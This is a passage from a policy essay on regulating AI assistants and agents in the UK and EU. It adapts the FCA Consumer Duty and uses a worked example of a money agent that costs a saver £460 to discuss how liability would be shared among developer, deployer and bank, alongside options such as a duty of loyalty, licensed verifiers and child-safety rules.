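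Smaller companies face higher reporting costs per user. If the full schedule cost £50,000 a year, it would add 1p per user for an assistant with five million users and £10 per user for a credit union's chatbot with 5,000.

The FCA already adjusts its demands to a firm's size. Insurers report value measures only for products with more than £400,000 in premiums and 3,000 policies. Under the new incident rules, about 90% of firms regulated only by the FCA will provide a "standard" report instead of a more detailed one, according to *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*. Developers could also take over much of the work for small deployers by including change logs and standard usage figures in the service they sell them.

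A threshold based only on size would miss some serious risks. A companion app with 3,000 lonely users may need closer supervision than a recipe assistant with 3 million. The regulator could require every deployer to report serious incidents and keep records of its agents' actions. It could apply the rest of the schedule only to assistants that are large or used for high-risk purposes.

The regulator is also limited in what it can monitor. Rathi said in June 2026 that the FCA handles a billion rows of data a day and was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. But a conversation about a pension is harder to monitor than a share trade, because somebody has to interpret it, whereas a trade has a price, a size and a time. Better monitoring could also tempt supervisors to react to every small variation, and Mills warns that this might discourage innovation unless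 the FCA sets sensible thresholds.

If a regulator collected data it didn't use, users would bear the privacy risk and companies would bear the cost for no benefit. The regulator could start with change logs, incident reports and a few outcome tests, which contain little personal information, and ask for sampled conversations only once it has enough trained people to review them.

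## What would an outcome duty on AI assistants say, and who would answer for breaches?

Knowing that an assistant has failed helps its users only if the law specifies which failures the company had to prevent and who must pay for them. This section adapts the Consumer Duty to specify both, as an illustration rather than an existing proposal.

The central rule could read: "A company that offers an AI assistant to the public must act to deliver good outcomes for the people who use it." For most uses, the company would only have to prevent foreseeable harm. In finance and health, it would also have to meet standards drawn from existing rules and professional practice.

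| Part of the Consumer Duty | Version for AI assistants | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Do not deceive users or exploit their weaknesses | Easily |
| Foreseeable harm | Prevent harm that a prudent company would expect, including harm from some refusals | Easily |
| Target market | Assess each important use, whether or not the company intended it | Needs changing |
| Fair value | Count personal data and skewed recommendations as part of the price | Needs changing |
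| Consumer understanding | Test what users believe after reading an answer | Needs changing |
| Consumer support | Let users stop an agent, reverse its actions, complain and reach a person | Easily, with additions |
| Monitoring | Track results by use and by group of users | Needs changing |
| Board report | Review failures and fixes every year | Easily |
| No counterpart | Keep an agent within a mandate that its user can check and withdraw | New |
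| No counterpart | Warn deployers before changing a model | New |

### Uses instead of a target market

A general-purpose assistant is meant for nearly everyone, so defining its target market would not help the company that owns it find out whom it might harm. Assessing its uses makes more sense. The company would list the uses it advertises and those common in its logs, then test the assistant wherever a bad answer could do serious damage.

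Companies would be tempted to disclaim responsibility for difficult uses. If a company's terms forbid financial questions but people ask them anyway and the assistant answers, the duty should still apply. The threshold for testing should also depend on how many people are affected, not only on their share of the total. If 2% of an assistant's 20 million users ask about pensions, that is 400,000 people.

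### Fair value when the service is free

The Consumer Duty already treats personal data as part of the price. Users of an assistant funded by advertising or referral fees may also lose out by ending up with worse products.

Suppose an assistant is free to use, but banks pay its owner £40 for each customer it sends them. 5% of users open an account this way, and these customers earn £100 a year less than they would with the best alternative. The owner receives an average of £2 per user, while users lose an average of £5 in the first year. A £2 subscription would therefore cost users less in total, but the 95% who don't open an account are better off with the free version. A fair value assessment has to look separately at the 5% who pay for everyone else, because an average would hide their losses.

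The company could measure the effect by asking the assistant the same questions with and without information about who pays the company, then comparing what the two sets of recommendations would cost users. It also needs to assess its subscriptions. It can reasonably give paying users a stronger model, but the free one must still meet the minimum standard of protection from harm. If the free model handles pension guarantees badly, it should refer people elsewhere. Mills also warns that AI-enabled pricing could make it harder to tell harmless personalisation from charging some people more for nothing extra.

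### Understanding, support and monitoring

Because an assistant writes a new answer each time, its owner would have to test samples of answers, for example by asking readers what they now believe about their pension and what they plan to do.

With an agent, the user also needs to understand the permission she has given. She should know how much money the agent can move, where it can send the money and how to stop the agent. Consent given once at the start may not be enough, so the duty could require the company to ask again at intervals, or when the agent gains a new function.

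Support would include access to a person for complex or sensitive problems. This could be affordable for a free service. If one in 10,000 of an assistant's 100 million users needed a person each month, and each case cost £20, the total would be £200,000 a month.

Monitoring is harder to transfer to AI assistants because the company often cannot see what users did next. It would have to combine the logs, tests and complaints in the data schedule with user surveys. The board report needs less adaptation. Its main value would be to show evidence of harm to the people who also see the growth and revenue figures.

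### What the Consumer Duty lacks

The Consumer Duty assumes that a customer or an employee makes each important decision. But an AI agent may act weeks after its user gave permission, and across several companies. Mills notes that the UK has no standard way for consumers to delegate financial decisions to an agent, and no register of companies that operate agents. A bank may therefore be unable to tell whether an instruction comes from a genuine agent or an impostor.

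The other gap concerns developers. The FCA leaves IT suppliers outside the Duty, which makes sense for a company that rents out servers, but a developer can change how thousands of deployers' assistants answer by updating one model. An outcome duty would need to place some obligations on developers, even if they never deal with the user.

### An agent chooses the wrong account

A woman keeps £20,000 in an easy-access account that pays 3.5%. She uses a money agent that a start-up built on a large developer's model. The agent has standing permission to move her savings to a better rate. It finds an account that advertises 4.2% and transfers the money.

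The new account pays 4.2% only in a year when the customer makes no withdrawals, and 1.2% otherwise. The agent has access to records showing that the woman takes money out in most months and replaces it after payday. She earns about £240 over the year instead of £700, a loss of £460.

An investigation finds that 4,000 of the start-up's users have lost similar amounts, or £1.84 million in total. Three companies contributed:

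| Company | What went wrong | What a prudent company would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An update made the model more likely to overlook conditions in long documents | Tested for this, warned deployers and kept the old version available while they checked the new one |
| Start-up (deployer) | It switched to the new version without repeating its tests, which had never included savers who make withdrawals | Tested the agent on realistic savers and compared its choices with what they later earned |
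| New bank | Its data feed for agents gave the 4.2% rate but left the condition in a linked document | Included the condition beside the rate |

The start-up should bear the largest share of the responsibility. It chose the task, knew the users' habits and could have caught both of the other companies' mistakes. The bank's share depends on whether it knew that agents relied on its feed. The bank would also have to show that 1.2% was fair value for the people who ended up with it.

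The developer's responsibility is the hardest to decide. If it had to pay for every deployer's failure, it might forbid financial uses or charge small companies more. But *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important liability gaps remain, especially for model developers. A compromise would make the developer answer for faults it knew about or should have found, for failing to announce changes, and for withholding records that an investigator needs.

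The woman should not have to work out these shares. The law could require the start-up to compensate her in full and then recover contributions from the others. If the start-up were responsible for 50%, the bank for 30% and the developer for 20%, the start-up would pay out £1.84 million and recover £920,000. The start-up must have the money to do this, so the regulator might require insurance. It would also need a legal right to the contributions, since a small company can rarely negotiate one from a large developer.

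Her old bank probably did nothing wrong, because it followed an instruction that she had authorised the agent to give. It might still be wary of such instructions. According to Albu, the FCA has told firms to weigh the liabilities that could come from accepting them. Mills expects banks that cannot allocate liability for a third party's agent to make customers confirm every step themselves. Uncertainty about who pays could therefore stop people from delegating anything, even tasks that agents do well.

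Nobody can sue the agent, because AI systems have no legal personality. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, on this point.

### Senior managers and reasonable steps

In UK finance, individuals can also answer for a company's failure. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm makes named people responsible for the main parts of its business, records each person's responsibilities in a formal statement, and obtains the FCA's approval. The FCA can then act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking a rule in the area they were responsible for.

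The FCA has to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament had originally put the burden on managers to show that they had taken them, but dropped that approach in 2016. A manager can therefore escape a penalty even when customers have suffered serious losses.

Suppose the start-up is subject to the regime and its head of technology is responsible for the agent. She would have a good defence if she had required new tests before every change of model, checked that her team ran them, and had no reason to suspect that they had skipped one, but a weak defence if she had simply trusted the developer's description of the update. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 after a failed computer migration, because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly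 supervised its main IT supplier.

Mills expects AI that acts with little supervision to strain the regime, because a manager may find it hard to show that anyone had meaningful control. Firms wanted guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, but did not ask him to recommend a different model of accountability. Better testing tools could help by giving managers something definite to do and document. Mills also sees personal accountability as a check on companies that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growth.

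The regime might not cover the start-up, because it has traditionally excluded companies authorised only to provide payment services. It would not cover the developer, and a wider duty on assistants could not depend on the FCA approving executives of companies outside finance. The Online Safety Act offers a more limited precedent. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for how the service answers Ofcom's demands for information. That manager can commit an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the service complies.

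### Compensation, evidence and fines

If the start-up is authorised, the woman can complain to it and, if she gets no satisfactory answer within eight weeks, go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. The woman does not need a lawyer or an expert on AI models, and the decision binds the start-up if she accepts it.

The ombudsman has recently charged firms around £650 for each case beyond a small free allowance, so a company would often save money by paying her £460 rather than contesting her complaint. That helps people with small claims, but a start-up facing 4,000 complaints could owe more in fees than in compensation. The Consumer Duty would also require the firm to consider redress for users who had not complained.

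In court, the woman would normally have to prove that the start-up broke a duty to her and that the breach caused her loss, but the evidence is in the companies' logs. If a company failed to keep the required records of what its agent did, an outcome duty could require the court to presume that the agent was at fault unless the company showed otherwise. This would be fairer than presuming fault whenever a user loses money, because even good financial decisions can turn out badly.

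Fines do not compensate users. Under its published policy, the FCA first removes any profit from the breach. In many cases involving firms, it then starts from a figure of up to 20% of the relevant revenue, adjusts it for the firm's conduct and for deterrence, and usually takes off 30% for early settlement. If the start-up earned £5 million from its savings feature, the FCA chose 10% and no other adjustments applied, the fine would be £500,000, or £350,000 after the discount.

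### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive offers another route to compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. As Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains, the directive covers digital products, including AI systems, and reduces the burden of proof for claimants. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

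Courts will sometimes presume part of the claim unless the company disproves it. For example, they must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. Reed Smith, a law firm, expects these presumptions to increase companies' risk of litigation. The directive also lets claimants pursue the maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of a model inside another company's agent. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), companies cannot use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people.

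The directive would not help the woman with the savings, even if she lived in France. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it covers physical harm, property damage and data loss, and she has lost only money. A separate AI Liability Directive would have covered purely financial losses where a company was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal.

The directive could help someone whose AI agent deleted their family photographs, but it is less certain to help someone harmed by bad medical advice. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) notes that information itself is not a product, so a company might argue that a harmful answer was only information. A claimant would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the answer. Courts have not yet settled the question.

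### A duty of loyalty

Some American proposals would make the company that owns an AI agent act loyally towards the agent's users, much as a trustee must towards a beneficiary. The company could not let its own interests, or those of anyone who pays it, influence the agent's choices without the user's informed consent. The duty is attractive because users can seldom see why an agent chose one product over another.

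If the new bank in the savings case had secretly paid the start-up £40 for each account, the payment itself would breach a strict duty of loyalty. The woman would not have to prove that the account was worse for her. In English law, a fiduciary must normally hand over such a profit even if the client has lost nothing. For 4,000 users, the start-up would have to give up £160,000. Under an outcome duty, it could be held responsible only after somebody had measured the harm.

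In the original case, however, there was no payment, and a duty of loyalty alone would leave the woman without her £460, because carelessness does not breach that duty. The Court of Appeal drew this distinction in 1996 in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew*, where it held that a solicitor who had made an honest mistake could be liable for negligence but had not broken his fiduciary duty.

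The American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another objection in 2019, in response to proposals for similar duties on social media companies. They doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while its directors owed duties to shareholders who profit from advertising. The same conflict would arise with an assistant funded by referral fees. A supporter could accept this and say that such companies should make money another way.

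*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) uses the law on human agents to identify what could go wrong, but takes its solutions from software engineering. Riedl argues that the division of work between a user's software and a company's servers can control an AI agent, arguably more strongly than legal discipline can. In the savings case, the old bank's servers could hold any transfer above a set amount until the woman approved it. This would limit the damage from a careless agent as well as a disloyal one, but she would still have to notice the withdrawal condition.

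### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw a regulator's licence if the companies it oversaw did not meet the outcomes.

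For AI agents that move users' money, the government might require that no more than one in 1,000 transfers leave a user materially worse off than if the money had stayed where it was. A private regulator could test an agent on thousands of simulated savers, including some who make frequent withdrawals, and monitor it after each change of model. It could pay higher salaries than a public body can, and competition would give it a reason to find cheaper and better tests. The government would have to judge perhaps ten private regulators instead of hundreds of deployers.

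Competition between regulators could also reward leniency, because the start-up may choose the one least likely to delay a release. Credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, so the government still needs a sound way to measure what happened to savers.

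Several US states have adopted parts of the idea, in weaker forms:

- **California:** In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and a companion law that creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the aim as checking whether safeguards work as intended.
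- **Illinois:** Large AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. The auditor checks compliance with the state's safety law, so this is closer to enforcing a management-based rule than to a market in outcomes.
- **Connecticut:** The legislature passed a voluntary pilot in which outside experts assess products against safety standards set by the state, according to Fathom, which campaigns for this approach.
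- **Virginia:** The state has only ordered a study of the idea (Fathom, 2026).

A voluntary scheme needs to give companies a reason to join. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier version of the California plan that would have given certified companies some protection from liability. A certificate might be useful evidence that the start-up had taken care. But if it blocked the users' claims altogether, the 4,000 users would bear the £1.84 million loss, even though they had no say in choosing the verifier.

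### Detailed rules for defined risks

A detailed rule could have prevented the loss more directly. It would require an agent to show the user the old rate, the new rate and any condition that could reduce the new rate, then wait for confirmation before moving savings. The start-up would know exactly what to build, and a supervisor could test it in an afternoon without tracing anyone's interest payments.

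The rule would burden careful users. If the agent made 40 small transfers a year, the woman would soon confirm them without reading. The regulator could limit the requirement to large transfers or new accounts, but would then have to choose the limits and revise them as agents changed. The rule would also not cover a harmful feature that nobody had listed, such as a 60-day wait to withdraw the money.

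Detailed rules suit risks that recur in much the same form, and children's use is the leading example. A regulator can enforce a ban on companion chatbots having sexual conversations with children without first measuring a child's welfare. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* reports that US states are moving from broad frameworks towards targeted rules of this kind, covering child safety, professional services and companion chatbots.

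Even these rules are difficult to draft. FPF's *The Chatbot Moment* finds that small changes to the definition of a chatbot can greatly alter which products a bill covers. A money agent that works in the background and rarely converses might fall outside many definitions. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which wants stronger regulation, told Maryland legislators that their chatbot bill defined key terms poorly and was inconsistent about which companies it covered. US rules may also face constitutional challenges. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) tried to reduce that risk when they drafted the model law in *People-First Chatbot Bill*.

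A rule for children also requires companies to find out which users are children. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's SB 1119 would make operators of companion chatbots verify users' ages, in line with a law that makes app developers request an age signal from the operating system or app store. An AI agent that handles money could use the same signal to turn away children. No comparable signal could show whether an adult had understood the withdrawal condition on a savings account.
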